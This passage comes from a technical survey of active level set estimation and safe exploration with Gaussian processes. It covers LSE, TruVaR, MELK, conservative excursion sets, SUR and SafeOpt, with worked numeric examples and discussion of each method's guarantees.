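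| −0.9 at x = 3 | above | [−0.05, 2], above | above | [−1.09, −0.70], below | below |

After the second reading, the new interval at x = 1 is [−0.71, 2.48]. This contains the old interval, [−0.69, 2], so intersecting the two leaves the old one unchanged. After the third reading, the algorithm puts x = 2 in the "above" set because the lower end of its interval is within ε of the threshold h, even though the interval contains h.

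LSE classifies x = 1 without measuring there. The reading at x = 3 is lower than the model's prediction of −0.67, which raises the estimate at x = 1 from 0.92 to 1.02, since a smooth curve that falls more steeply on one side of x = 2 is probably higher on the other. Saving this measurement depends on the kernel being right. With the same four readings and a length scale of 0.5, the lower end of the confidence interval at x = 1 would be about −1.7 and the point would remain undecided.

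### How many measurements, and how accurate a map?

The theorem for LSE uses the Bayesian multiplier for a finite set. For five inputs and δ = 0.05, this is 3.2 in the first round and 4.0 in the fourth, not the 2 used above. If the prior variance is at most 1, LSE stops after at most T rounds, where T is the smallest whole number with

T / (β²γ) ≥ 2 / (ε² log(1 + 1/λ)),

where λ is again the noise variance and β and γ take their values at round T. If f is a draw from the prior, the map is ε-accurate with probability at least 1 − δ.

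The first part follows from a bound on the largest ambiguity among undecided points. A point's ambiguity is at most half the length of its interval, and hence at most βσ. The largest ambiguity cannot increase between rounds, because intervals only shrink and labels are permanent. Its square in round T is therefore at most the average of β²σ² over the T measurements. The information gain limits the sum of the σ² to 2γ/log(1 + 1/λ), so the largest ambiguity in round T is at most β√(2γ/(T log(1 + 1/λ))). Once this bound falls below ε, every remaining point satisfies one of the two labelling rules.

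This argument doesn't involve the true function, so LSE will stop within the theorem's limit on measurements and return a complete map even if the model is wrong. The prior is needed only for the second part, to ensure that the intervals contain f. The same proof therefore works under the frequentist reading, with a multiplier based on the norm bound B, but β is then larger and grows with γ. For a Matérn 3/2 kernel in three dimensions, the general bounds allow both β² and γ to grow like √T. The left-hand side then need not grow at all, and the theorem gives no useful limit on the number of measurements.

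Even in the Bayesian version, the limit is very loose. For the five-point grid it is roughly 16,000 measurements, although six at each point, 30 in all, would bring every βσ below 0.2. The limit is loose mostly because the proof bounds the last ambiguity by an average that includes the large early ones. The theorem is more informative about how the number of measurements grows with the required accuracy. For a squared exponential kernel, halving ε quadruples that number, ignoring logarithmic factors.

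In an ε-accurate map, every point labelled "above" has f(x) ≥ h − ε and every point labelled "below" has f(x) ≤ h + ε. With probability 1 − δ, this holds for all points of D together, but the guarantee does not limit how many points are on the wrong side of the threshold. If ε is 0.05 and chlorophyll changes by 0.1 units per metre near the boundary, the mapped boundary can be off by half a metre. Where the concentration changes by only 0.01 units per metre, the error can reach five metres. A point labelled "above" can also have a value as low as h − ε, which may be unsafe if values below h do harm. A user who needs "above" to imply f(x) ≥ h can run LSE with the threshold h + ε, but some points with values up to h + 2ε can then be labelled "below".

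### Tests on a lake and a computer network

Gotovos and colleagues tested LSE on the Lake Zurich data and on round-trip signal times to 1,768 internet servers around the world. For the server data, the inputs were longitude and latitude, and the threshold was 200 milliseconds. They used 200 servers to fit the kernel and the other 1,568 for the test. They scored the results by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of points labelled "above" that are truly above the threshold) and recall (the share of points truly above the threshold that were labelled "above").

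On both data sets, LSE and straddle performed about equally well, as expected from such similar rules, and both clearly outperformed measuring where σ was largest. Choosing 30 points at a time required only a few extra measurements, provided that the algorithm updated σ after each choice. Taking the 30 highest-scoring points without these updates did much worse, because the points clustered together. In the lake, measuring one point at a time required more than six times as much travel as measuring in batches of 30 to reach an F1 score of 0.95.

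They also set the threshold as a fraction ω of the unknown maximum of f, which is useful for finding hotspots when typical concentrations vary over the year. The algorithm must then also estimate the maximum, so it measures the point with the longest interval among those that are undecided or might be the maximum. The bound on the number of measurements grows by a factor of (1 + ω)², which is about 3 for the lake test's ω = 0.74. A version of straddle that used the current estimate of the maximum got stuck on a wrong value.

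These experiments barely test the theorem. All the LSE runs with one measurement at a time used β = 3, whereas the theorem's formula gives about 5 in the first round for the 10,000 points of the lake grid. Gotovos and colleagues also generated the 10,000 "true" lake values by fitting a Gaussian process to 2,024 measurements and drawing from its posterior, so the function suits a Gaussian-process model by construction. The server data are a harder test in this respect, but an F1 score does not show how often a stated guarantee holds.

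### Measurements with different costs

LSE evaluates each candidate separately and ignores what a reading there would reveal about its neighbours. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) proposes a rule, TruVaR, that takes this into account. TruVaR uses a target width η and a cost c(x) for each measurement. For every candidate x, it computes how far a reading at x would reduce the sum of max(β²σ²(z), η²) over all undecided points z, divides that reduction by c(x), and measures the candidate with the highest ratio. Because each term is truncated at η², making a point more certain than the target does not raise the ratio. When all undecided points have reached the target, to within a small tolerance, η shrinks by a fixed factor and the next stage begins. The rule takes little computation because σ does not depend on the value of the reading, so the algorithm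 need not average over possible results.

On the five-point grid after the first reading, LSE measures at x = 4, the most ambiguous point. A reading at x = 3 would lower the summed variance of the undecided points by 1.73, compared with 1.37 for x = 4, because a reading at x = 3 is informative about both of its neighbours. TruVaR therefore measures at x = 3 if the measurement costs are equal.

When all measurements of the lake data had equal costs, TruVaR, LSE and straddle performed similarly. When Bogunovic and colleagues added costs for horizontal travel and for depth, TruVaR often took several readings at different depths in one place before moving on. It reached a given F1 score at much lower cost than LSE, which ignored these costs when choosing measurements. In another simulation, TruVaR could choose between readings with noise variances of 0.05, 0.001 and 0.000001, at costs of 2, 10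 and 15. By mixing them, it outperformed LSE at each fixed noise level.

TruVaR still plans only one measurement ahead. *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation* (Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor, 2023) plans a fixed number of measurements together, as a series of one-dimensional searches. On air-quality data, the paper reported about one fifth the estimation error of competing algorithms at less than half their cost.

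The guarantee for TruVaR assumes that the function is drawn from the prior and that variance reductions have diminishing returns, meaning that earlier readings never make a new one more useful. TruVaR's definition of ε-accuracy is stricter near the boundary than LSE's, because it requires every labelled point to be on the correct side of the threshold h and every undecided point to have a value within ε/2 of h. Its bound is also tighter than LSE's when ε is well below the standard deviation of the noise, because the part that grows as 1/ε² is then proportional to the noise variance. Bogunovic and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong model and of learning hyperparameters during the search to future work.

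### How hard is this particular function?

To classify every point correctly with LSE, one has to set ε below the smallest gap |f(x) − h| in the domain. The bound on the number of measurements then treats every point as if it were that close to the threshold. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (Mason, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021) starts instead from the number of measurements that any algorithm must make for the particular function.

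Suppose that f is linear in known features of x and the noise is normal with variance 1. Let p be a plan that assigns a share of the measurements to each input, and let v(x) be the variance of the estimate at x, multiplied by the total number of measurements. An algorithm that returns the exact level set with probability 1 − δ needs at least

2 log(1/(2.4δ)) × min over p of max over x of v(x)/(f(x) − h)²

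measurements on average. The ideal plan concentrates on inputs that are near the threshold or hard to estimate.

In the simplest case, where inputs carry no information about each other, the minimum is the sum of 1/(f(x) − h)² over all inputs. If f is 1 away from the threshold h at 99 inputs and 0.1 away at one, the sum is 99 + 100 = 199. Treating all 100 inputs as if f were 0.1 away gives 10,000, about fifty times as much.

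The ideal plan depends on f, which is unknown at the start. MELK, an algorithm by Mason and colleagues, approximates this plan in rounds. In round t it chooses the plan that minimizes the largest v(x) among undecided inputs, and takes enough readings to estimate f at these inputs with an error of about 2⁻ᵗ. Then it labels every input whose estimate is more than 2 × 2⁻ᵗ from the threshold h. It takes most of its measurements in later rounds, when only inputs with f close to h remain undecided. In the linear case, the total number of measurements matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

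MELK needs no prior, but it assumes that the noise has finite variance and that some function g in the RKHS stays within a distance ζ of f at every input. Inputs where f is within roughly (√r‖g‖ + ζ)√γ of the threshold may be classified on either side, where r is a small constant that the user sets. The guarantee therefore allows for a misspecified model, and a larger ζ widens this unreliable zone. The user can run the algorithm without knowing ζ or ‖g‖, but then can't tell how wide the zone is.

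MELK's theoretical advantage did not carry over to the main simulation, where it and TruVaR performed very similarly. Mason and colleagues drew functions from a Gaussian process on 200 points, with a noise variance of 1, and set the threshold so that 10% of the values were above it. For this comparison they replaced their own confidence intervals with μ ± 3σ because, they argued, theoretically justified multipliers tend to be too conservative.

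### A random multiplier

Nearly every experiment so far used a smaller β than the theory requires. Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, draw β at random instead of choosing it. In each round they sample β² from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and measure at the point with the highest value of βσ(x) − |μ(x) − h|, with negative values set to zero. The average β is about 1.25, and only 5% of draws exceed 2.45. The distribution doesn't depend on the number of inputs or rounds, so the method also works on continuous domains.

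With this distribution, a point that might be misclassified can still be considered for measurement. The probability that a random β exceeds b is exp(−b²/2), the same expression that bounds the tail of the normal distribution in the Bayesian band. The chance that the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) reaches the threshold is therefore at least the posterior probability that the function's value at x is on the opposite side of the threshold from μ(x).

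Each point is classified by the side of h on which μ(x) lies, so none are left undecided. The loss is |f(x) − h| at a misclassified point and zero at a correctly classified one. Inatsu and colleagues prove that after t measurements the expected loss, averaged over the domain and over functions drawn from the prior, is at most 2√(γ/(t log(1 + 1/λ))). This guarantee is weaker than ε-accuracy, since the average can be low even when a small region is badly wrong. A bound that holds with 95% probability is available, but it is twenty times larger.

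Inatsu and colleagues tested the method on a silicon ingot for solar cells, using 200 measurements to find defective areas among 6,586 positions. It did at least as well as straddle with β = 3, LSE and the other rules in the comparison. The results were less clear with five inputs. On one of three artificial functions, purely random measurement gave the best maps for the first 300 or so of 500 measurements. Inatsu and colleagues say that adding randomness does not dramatically improve on a fixed β in practice. The benefit is mainly that there is now a proof for a rule people might actually use.

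### Continuous and high-dimensional domains

LSE can miss a small region that falls between its grid points, while a fine grid makes every round slow. The algorithm C2LSE of Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, searches the continuous domain directly for the point with the largest value of

σ(x) / max(ε, |μ(x) − h|).

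Without ε, the score would be very large wherever μ equals h, and the algorithm would keep measuring there. A small ε keeps the measurements near boundaries already found, and increasing it spreads them out.

The number of measurements in the theorem has the same form as for LSE, but β is now a constant. For β = 1.96, any one point satisfies the accuracy condition with probability 95%, meaning that it either has the correct label or is undecided with a value within 2ε of h. The proof assumes that the posterior is the correct distribution of f(x). This guarantee applies to each point separately, whereas the LSE guarantee covers all grid points at once, so on average up to 5% of a large set of test points could violate the condition.

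C2LSE did best where the superlevel set was many small islands covering about 8% of the domain in total. The other algorithms often kept measuring around the islands they had already found. C2LSE's advantage was slight where the set was larger and less scattered. Ngo and colleagues also used C2LSE to find the rotations, scalings and shears of an image under which a digit classifier's error stays below 4%. They chose ε from five values but left the other algorithms at their recommended settings, which may have favoured C2LSE.

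With a hundred or more inputs, the straddle score is hard to maximise, and σ is large almost everywhere, so straddle hardly differs from random sampling. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) restricts most of the search to small boxes called trust regions. Each box has its own Gaussian process, and the algorithm normally measures the point with the highest straddle score in any box. The centre of each box moves to the point inside it where the predicted value is closest to h. A box grows while its range of plausible values is centred near h, and shrinks otherwise. When a box becomes too small, the algorithm discards it and starts another where a model of the whole domain gives the highest straddle score.

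This method, TRLSE, was at least as accurate as the methods it was compared with on most of eight problems with 10 to 1,000 inputs. On the two problems with 1,000 inputs, straddle found almost none of the superlevel set. But TRLSE needed about 16 hours of computation on a function with 200 inputs, compared with 19 minutes for straddle.

The guarantee again assumes a draw from the prior and concerns one point at a time, and it applies only outside the boxes. There, with probability at least Φ(β), where Φ is the normal distribution function, a label is wrong by at most

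ε = (β/κ) √( 2γ / (N log(1 + 1/λ)) ).

Here N is the number of boxes started so far, γ is the maximum information gain for N readings, and κ ≤ 1 measures how well the program maximises the score. The many measurements inside the boxes do not count towards N. If readings at different points carry no information about each other, γ equals (N/2) log(1 + 1/λ) and the bound is β/κ, no better than the prior. The bound is informative only if the kernel implies strong correlations over long distances. In their experiments, Ngo and colleagues adjusted the priors on the kernel's hyperparameters to the number of inputs. They followed earlier work that uses longer length scales in high dimensions, which amounts to assuming a simpler function.

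## How can a whole region be certified, and not only single points?

The guarantees for C2LSE and TRLSE hold for one point at a time, but a region is safe only if every point in it is safe. If each of 20 points is safe with probability 95% and their values are independent, the probability that all 20 are safe is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To reach 95% for the whole set, each point would need a probability of about 99.7%.

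Positive correlation raises the probability that all 20 points are safe, because unsafe points then tend to occur together. If the 20 values are jointly normal and every pair has the same correlation, the probabilities are as follows.

| Correlation between any two points | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that all 20 points are safe | 36% | 66% | 86% | 95% |

Certifying a region depends on the correlation between points after the measurements, which can be much lower than the prior correlation given by the kernel. In the five-point example used above for LSE, the correlation between f(1) and f(2) falls from 0.61 to 0.15 after the four readings.

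The union bound behind the Bayesian confidence band covers all points at once but doesn't account for the correlation between the function's values at different points. Statisticians who study excursion sets (their usual name for superlevel sets) instead calculate the joint probability that the function is above the threshold everywhere in the set they want to report.

### From point probabilities to sets

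The starting point is the coverage function p(x), the posterior probability that f(x) ≥ h. (It is unrelated to coverage in the sense of how often a stated region contains the truth.) For a Gaussian process,

p(x) = Φ( (μ(x) − h) / σ(x) ),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. The Vorob'ev quantile with cut-off q is the set of all x with p(x) ≥ q. Raising q shrinks the set. With q = 0.5 it contains the points where the posterior mean is at least h, which is the map most people would draw. The Vorob'ev expectation uses the cut-off that makes the volume of the set equal to the expected volume of the true one. *Uncertainty Quantification and Experimental Design for Large-Scale Linear Inverse Problems* (2021) notes that Robbins's theorem gives this expected volume, which is the integral of p(x).

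None of these sets comes with a joint guarantee. Bolin and Lindgren (2012), in *Excursion and contour uncertainty regions for latent Gaussian models*, therefore look for the largest set C that satisfies

Pr( f(x) ≥ h for every x in C, given the data ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Later work calls this region a conservative estimate. Its complement contains every unsafe point with probability at least 1 − δ, so the complement is a confidence region for the unsafe set.

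In the five-point example, p(x) after the four readings is 1.00, 0.97, 0.83, 0.00 and 0.00. These sum to 2.8, so the Vorob'ev expectation is x = 0, 1 and 2. LSE, which tolerated errors of up to ε = 0.2, labelled the same three points "above", but the probability that all three values are at least 0 is only 81%. The conservative estimate at the 95% level is x = 0 and x = 1, whose values are both at least 0 with probability 97%. A band based on the union bound for five points at one fixed time has β = 3.03. Its lower edge at x = 1 is −0.60, so it would certify only x = 0.

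Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets*, compare the sets on an interval of length 1. They draw a function from a Matérn 3/2 process, measure it at ten points, and estimate the errors from 100 posterior draws.

| Set | Cut-off q | Probability that the whole set is above h | Mean length wrongly included | Mean length wrongly left out |
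|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vorob'ev expectation | 0.393 | 2% | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| Vorob'ev median | 0.5 | 7% | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| Pointwise 95% set | 0.95 | 87% | 0.0006 | 0.168 |
| Conservative estimate, 95% | 0.987 | 95% | 0.0001 | 0.187 |

The Vorob'ev median misclassifies the smallest total length, 0.096 compared with 0.099 for the Vorob'ev expectation, but both sets almost certainly contain some points below the threshold. The pointwise 95% set also has less than a 95% probability of lying entirely above the threshold. In this example, the conservative estimate corrects this by leaving out only about another 0.02 of the interval.

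### Computing the joint probability

The probability that thousands of correlated normal variables all exceed a threshold has no simple formula. Bolin and Lindgren sort the points by p(x), add them to the set one at a time, and use random sampling to update the joint probability after each addition. They stop just before the joint probability falls below 1 − δ. Because each calculation continues from the previous one, a single run gives the sets for all levels of δ.

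The method sorts points by p(x), so it considers only Vorob'ev quantiles, and a larger set of another shape may exist. The set it returns always lies between two sets that are easy to calculate. It can't extend beyond the points with p(x) ≥ 1 − δ, which would be the right answer if all values were perfectly correlated. It must include every point with p(x) ≥ 1 − δ/n, where n is the number of points, because the union bound already certifies those points together. *Calculating Probabilistic Excursion Sets and Related Quantities Using excursions* (Bolin and Lindgren, 2016) describes the R package excursions, which implements the method. *Estimating orthant probabilities of high dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2016) presents a faster sampling method that makes much finer grids practical.

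Bolin and Lindgren applied their method to fine-particle pollution in Piemonte, in northern Italy, on 30 January 2006. The model combined readings from 24 monitoring stations with weather, emissions and altitude. The places above the European limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre were around the main cities, including Turin and Novara. At a joint level of 90%, however, the areas certified as above or below the limit together covered only a small part of the region. They caution that the certified polluted area was small because the uncertainty was large, not because the air elsewhere was known to be clean.

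These joint probabilities are posterior probabilities, and they are exact only if the prior is right, including the kernel, its hyperparameters and the noise model. In the five-point example, changing the length scale from 1 to 0.5 lowers p(1) from 97% to 59%, and the conservative estimate shrinks to x = 0 alone. Bolin and Lindgren checked one of their sets against 50,000 random draws and found very close agreement, but the draws came from the same posterior as the set, so the check tests only the calculation, not the model. Measuring how often such sets contain unsafe points when the prior is wrong requires data that the model did not generate.

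Estimating the hyperparameters adds another source of error. The simplest approach treats the estimates as the true values. In simulations, Bolin and Lindgren got more accurate joint probabilities by averaging over several plausible combinations of hyperparameters, but this requires a full calculation for each combination. Azzimonti and colleagues use the simplest approach and acknowledge that a "conservative" estimate may not be conservative if the model is unreliable. They suggest comparing the results at the 95%, 99% and 99.5% levels. A stricter level removes points that barely qualified, but it gives little protection where the model is confident and wrong.

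The 95% also applies to only one reported set. An algorithm that acts on a new set in every round must divide δ among the rounds, as the Bayesian band does.

### Choosing the measurement that reduces the remaining error most

Stepwise uncertainty reduction (SUR) is a way of choosing measurements that takes the whole set into account. *Sequential design of computer experiments* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010) uses SUR to estimate the probability that an engineered system fails. The inputs are random, with a known distribution, and the system fails when f(x) is above a threshold. The failure probability is the volume of the excursion set, weighted by how likely each input is.

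Simulating random inputs takes too long when failures are rare. Estimating a failure probability of 0.002 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 50,000 runs, or 35 days at one minute per run. Averaging a Gaussian process's posterior probability of failure over the input distribution gives an estimate with far fewer simulator runs.

The ideal plan would choose each run with all later runs in mind, but the number of possible futures makes it impossible to compute. SUR treats each run as if it were the last. One first defines a number H that measures the remaining uncertainty. A common choice is the average of min(p(x), 1 − p(x)), the probability that x is on the wrong side in the current map. To score a candidate, the program then does the following:

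1. It takes a set of possible results for a run at the candidate, weighted by their probability under the current model. Bect and colleagues found 12 results sufficient.
2. For each result, it updates the model and recalculates H over a large sample of inputs.
3. It averages these values of H.

The next run uses the candidate with the lowest average. Bect and colleagues wanted H to be the squared error of the failure probability itself, but they found no formula for it, so they derived upper bounds based on misclassification. To save time, they do the calculation only at the inputs most likely to be misclassified, and 200 were enough in their tests.

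On the five-point grid, the expected number of misclassified points after the four readings is 0.19. On average, another reading would lower it to 0.18 at x = 1 or to 0.17 at x = 2. SUR would therefore measure at x = 2 again, even though LSE has already labelled that point and stopped. TruVaR also accounts for the effect of a reading on other points, but it uses only σ, which does not depend on the result. SUR requires more computation for each decision because p(x) depends on the result, so it must average over the possible results.

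Different choices of H suit different purposes. Chevalier and colleagues used the expected volume by which the estimated and true sets differ, as Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski (2018) describe in *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation*. Azzimonti and colleagues count only the safe volume left out of the conservative estimate, since the definition of that estimate already limits the volume wrongly included. Their rule takes more measurements inside the safe set than rules that concentrate on the boundary, because a point well inside may still have p(x) = 0.96, which is high enough for a map but not for a joint guarantee.

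They tested the rule on a computer model of a nuclear storage facility with two inputs, the density of plutonium dioxide and the thickness of water. A configuration counted as safe if its neutron multiplication factor was at most 0.92, which leaves a margin below the critical value of 1. After 15 initial runs and 60 chosen ones, the median volume that the rule wrongly left out, over ten starting designs, was 27% smaller than the median for a rule that reduces the average variance over the whole domain.

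When a function has more inputs, the conservative estimate can become too small to be useful. Azzimonti and colleagues tested functions with five inputs, drawn from a prior with a length scale of 0.2 on a domain of side 1. After 120 adaptive measurements, the estimate missed about a thousand times as much safe volume as it certified. The model was exactly right in this test, so the estimate was small because there was too little data.

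### Small sets and inputs nobody controls

An engineer can choose the dimensions of a part but not the temperature at which customers will use it. *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification*, by Ait Abdelmalek-Lomenech, Bect and Vazquez (2025), divides the inputs into x, which the engineer chooses, and s, which varies at random. The quantile set contains every x for which the probability of a bad outcome over s is at most some limit, such as 5%. The task is to find this set, and mapping the full boundary between good and bad outcomes in x and s together would waste runs on clearly unacceptable designs.

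An earlier SUR method for this problem minimises the expected misclassification of x. It is accurate but slow, because each score requires simulating many functions from the posterior. It also searches a fixed grid, and when only a tiny fraction of designs is acceptable, hardly any grid points fall near them.

Ait Abdelmalek-Lomenech and colleagues prove that minimising the SUR score is equivalent to maximising the expected change in the estimated set, with each changed point weighted by how certain its new label would be. They then drop the weights, so the criterion counts a changed label equally whether it is nearly certain or still doubtful. They also calculate the estimated set from the posterior mean alone. Before a run, the model gives a normal distribution for how the run will shift the posterior mean, so the method doesn't need to simulate whole functions. On three artificial problems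 of moderate difficulty, it took between a quarter and a half of the SUR method's total computing time. For small sets, they combine it with a sampling method that gradually moves the candidate points towards the acceptable designs.

### The failure probability of a runway detector

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) estimated how often a neural network fails to detect a runway during an aircraft's approach. A flight simulator produced an image for each combination of glide-slope angle and distance to the runway. Because the network either found the runway or missed it, the Gaussian process modelled the log-odds of failure, which a logistic function converted into a probability. The kernel was a Matérn 1/2 with a fixed length scale and signal variance.

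Each round added three simulator runs: one where σ was large, to explore; one to refine the boundary of the predicted failure region; and one at likely conditions inside that region. On a test problem with two separate failure regions, using 90 runs only to refine the boundary gave a 94% error in the failure probability, because the search concentrated on one region. Exploration alone gave an error of 4.4%, and combining all three gave 3.6%.

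For the runway detector, 999 runs found 571 failures, while sampling ordinary approaches at random would have found about six. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058. The same number of runs had given errors below 1% on three artificial problems with known answers, but nobody knows the detector's true failure probability. Moss and colleagues calculate the estimate by adding up the weights of all conditions where the model predicts failure with probability at least 0.5, so it includes no measure of uncertainty. A conservative estimate of the safe region would add an upper bound, because with posterior probability 95% the failure probability would be at most the total weight of the conditions outside that region.

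By 2023 the method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Moss and colleagues stress that the figure depends heavily on the assumed distribution of angles and distances, which they had not learned from flight data. It was also unclear whether the simulator's images match reality.

Many simulators' outputs jump as the inputs change, for instance when an airflow switches between patterns. In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) warn that a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel tends to blur such jumps and can put the boundary in the wrong place. They discard the output values and train a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the labels "above" and "below". In their tests, this often found the boundary with fewer simulator runs. But the classifier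 has no posterior distribution over functions, so it does not provide a joint probability that a region is safe.

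## How can an algorithm explore while measuring only at safe points?

In the five-point example, LSE took its second measurement at x = 4 and got a reading of −1.2, far below the threshold of 0. If x were a stimulation current, that measurement would have hurt the patient. The rules for certifying whole regions have the same drawback because they may also place the next measurement anywhere in the domain.

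SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues proposed in 2015, measures only at points that it has already certified as safe. Besides the Gaussian process and the seed set, it needs a Lipschitz constant L, the most that f can change per unit of distance, so f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′), where d(x, x′) is the distance between inputs x and x′.

### How SafeOpt chooses a measurement

The user supplies a finite set D of inputs, a kernel, a noise variance, the threshold h, the constant L and at least one safe seed. Each round has five steps:

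1. For every x, compute μ(x) ± βσ(x) and intersect it with the interval kept from earlier rounds, as in LSE. Call the result [l(x), u(x)]. Seeds start with the interval [h, ∞), so their lower end never falls below h.
2. Certify x′ as safe if some x that is already certified satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Find the expanders. These are the certified points x with u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one uncertified x′. If f(x) is as high as the band allows, precise measurement at x will certify x′.
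4. Find the potential maximisers, the certified points whose upper end u(x) is at least as high as the best lower end among all certified points.
5. Measure at the expander or potential maximiser with the widest interval.

When the user stops the algorithm, its answer is the certified point with the highest lower end.

SafeOpt measures at expanders because an ordinary optimiser confined to the certified points can get stuck. Sui and colleagues tested such an optimiser, which always measures at the certified point whose interval has the highest upper end. It neglected points at the edge of the region where f was only just above h, even when it had to expand past them to reach a higher peak. They compared it with SafeOpt on 100 random functions, starting from 100 different seeds on each. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best value that a safe search could reach.

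### A short run

In this example, the inputs run from 0 to 8 in steps of 0.5, the threshold is 0, and f(x) = 0.2 + 1.3 cos(0.8x). The function starts at 1.5, crosses zero near x = 2.2, stays negative until about 5.7 and returns to 1.5 near 7.9. Its steepest slope is 1.04, and the user sets L = 1.1. The kernel, noise variance and β = 2 are the same as in the LSE example, and the only seed is x = 0. The table shows the intervals at the first four inputs.

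| Latest reading | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 1.5 | Certified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 0 |
| 1.5 at x = 0 | [1.29, 1.68] | [0.35, 2] | [−0.69, 2] | [−1.41, 2] | 0 to 1 |
| 1.1 at x = 1 | [1.29, 1.68] | [1.04, 1.80] | [0.90, 1.30] | [−0.11, 1.50] | 0 to 1.5 |
| 0.7 at x = 1.5 | [1.29, 1.68] | [1.13, 1.70] | [0.91, 1.29] | [0.51, 0.89] | 0 to 1.5 |

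After the first reading, f(0) is at least 1.29, so f cannot drop below zero within a distance of 1.29/1.1 = 1.17. SafeOpt therefore certifies x = 0.5 and x = 1 as safe, even though the confidence interval at x = 1 still extends down to −0.69. It measures next at x = 1, which has the widest interval of the three certified points.

The reading at x = 1.5 does not certify x = 2, because the lower end of the interval at x = 1.5 would have to be at least 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. The upper end is 0.89, which is above 0.55, so x = 1.5 remains an expander. SafeOpt now measures at x = 0.5, where the interval is widest. When it returns to x = 1.5, a second reading of 0.7 raises the lower end to 0.56 and certifies x = 2, where f is 0.16. A reading of about 0.16 at x = 2 leaves no expanders, and from then on SafeOpt measures only at x = 0 and x = 0.5, the two remaining candidates for the maximum.

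A wrong value of L can cause harm even if the band is correct. With L = 0.5, SafeOpt would have certified everything up to x = 2.5 after the first reading. It would then have taken its second measurement at x = 2.5, where f is −0.34.

### The reachable set, and islands beyond it

How far could any algorithm get by this kind of reasoning? Suppose that it knows f to within ε at every point of a set S. In one step it can add every x′ for which some x in S satisfies

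f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Repeating this step from the seed set until the set stops changing gives the reachable set Rε. Sui and colleagues judge SafeOpt against the highest value of f in Rε instead of the highest value anywhere.

In the example, R₀ consists of the five inputs from 0 to 2, which are all the safe inputs on that side of the gap. With ε = 0.2, the reachable set ends at x = 1.5 because 0.67 − 0.2 − 0.55 is negative. On a one-dimensional grid with spacing s, expansion stops at the first point where f is below h + ε + Ls. A coarse grid or an unnecessarily large L therefore leaves out safe points near the boundary.

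The inputs from 6 to 8 are also safe, but SafeOpt never finds them. To see why, take any point g in the gap, where f(g) < h, with a certified point x to its left and an island point x′ to its right. Since f can rise by at most L per unit of distance,

f(x) ≤ f(g) + L·d(x, g) < h + L·d(x, x′).

If an unsafe point lies between x and x′, then f(x) − L·d(x, x′) is below h, and the algorithm cannot certify x′ from x, however precisely it measures f(x). This holds however narrow the unsafe gap is and however large f is in the safe region beyond it. With two or more input variables, the algorithm can sometimes reach x′ by going around the unsafe region.

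A better measurement rule would not let the algorithm certify the island. A function that equals f up to g and stays constant afterwards has the same Lipschitz constant and the same values on the left, but every point on the right is unsafe. An algorithm that knows only L cannot distinguish this function from f. If the user knows a safe point on the island, they can add it as a seed. A kernel that implies strong correlations over long distances, such as a periodic one, could also justify certifying the island, but the certificate would then depend on the period being correct.

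### The theorem and its safety proof

The SafeOpt theorem applies to a finite set of inputs and makes these assumptions:

- The RKHS norm of f is at most B.
- f has Lipschitz constant L.
- The noise has mean zero given everything that happened before, and its size never exceeds a fixed bound.
- There is at least one seed, and f(x) ≥ h at every seed.
- The multiplier β follows the formula of Srinivas and colleagues for functions of bounded norm.

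Two statements then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every point that SafeOpt measures is safe, for as long as it runs. And after at most T rounds, its answer is within ε of the highest value in Rε, where T is the smallest whole number with

T / (β²γ) ≥ 8(|R₀| + 1) / (ε² log(1 + 1/λ)).

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, give the full proof for a more general algorithm. The safety half takes only a few lines. Assume that the band contains f at all inputs in all rounds. Then f also lies in the intersections, so l(x) ≤ f(x) everywhere. The seeds are safe by assumption. Now suppose that all points certified before round t are safe, and that SafeOpt certifies x′ in round t. By the second step of the algorithm, there is a previously certified x with l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Therefore

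f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz condition, the second from the band, and the third from the certification rule. So x′ is also safe. By induction, every certified point is safe in every round, and SafeOpt measures only at certified points.

The safety guarantee is probabilistic only because the confidence band may fail to contain the function. Every measurement in the run is safe if the band holds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the safety of any of them if it fails. The user can derive the Lipschitz constant L from the norm bound B, for example as L = B/ℓ for the squared exponential kernel. L is then not an independent safeguard, because a value of B that is too small makes both the band too narrow and L too low.

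SafeOpt therefore has no other safeguard if the band is wrong. Because the algorithm intersects the intervals, once a lower end is too high it stays too high, and later readings cannot withdraw the certificates based on it. If old and new intervals are inconsistent, their intersection could be empty, which would reveal the problem, but none of the five steps checks for this. The choice of measurements adds to the risk, because SafeOpt measures where the interval is widest, which is where the data constrain f least.

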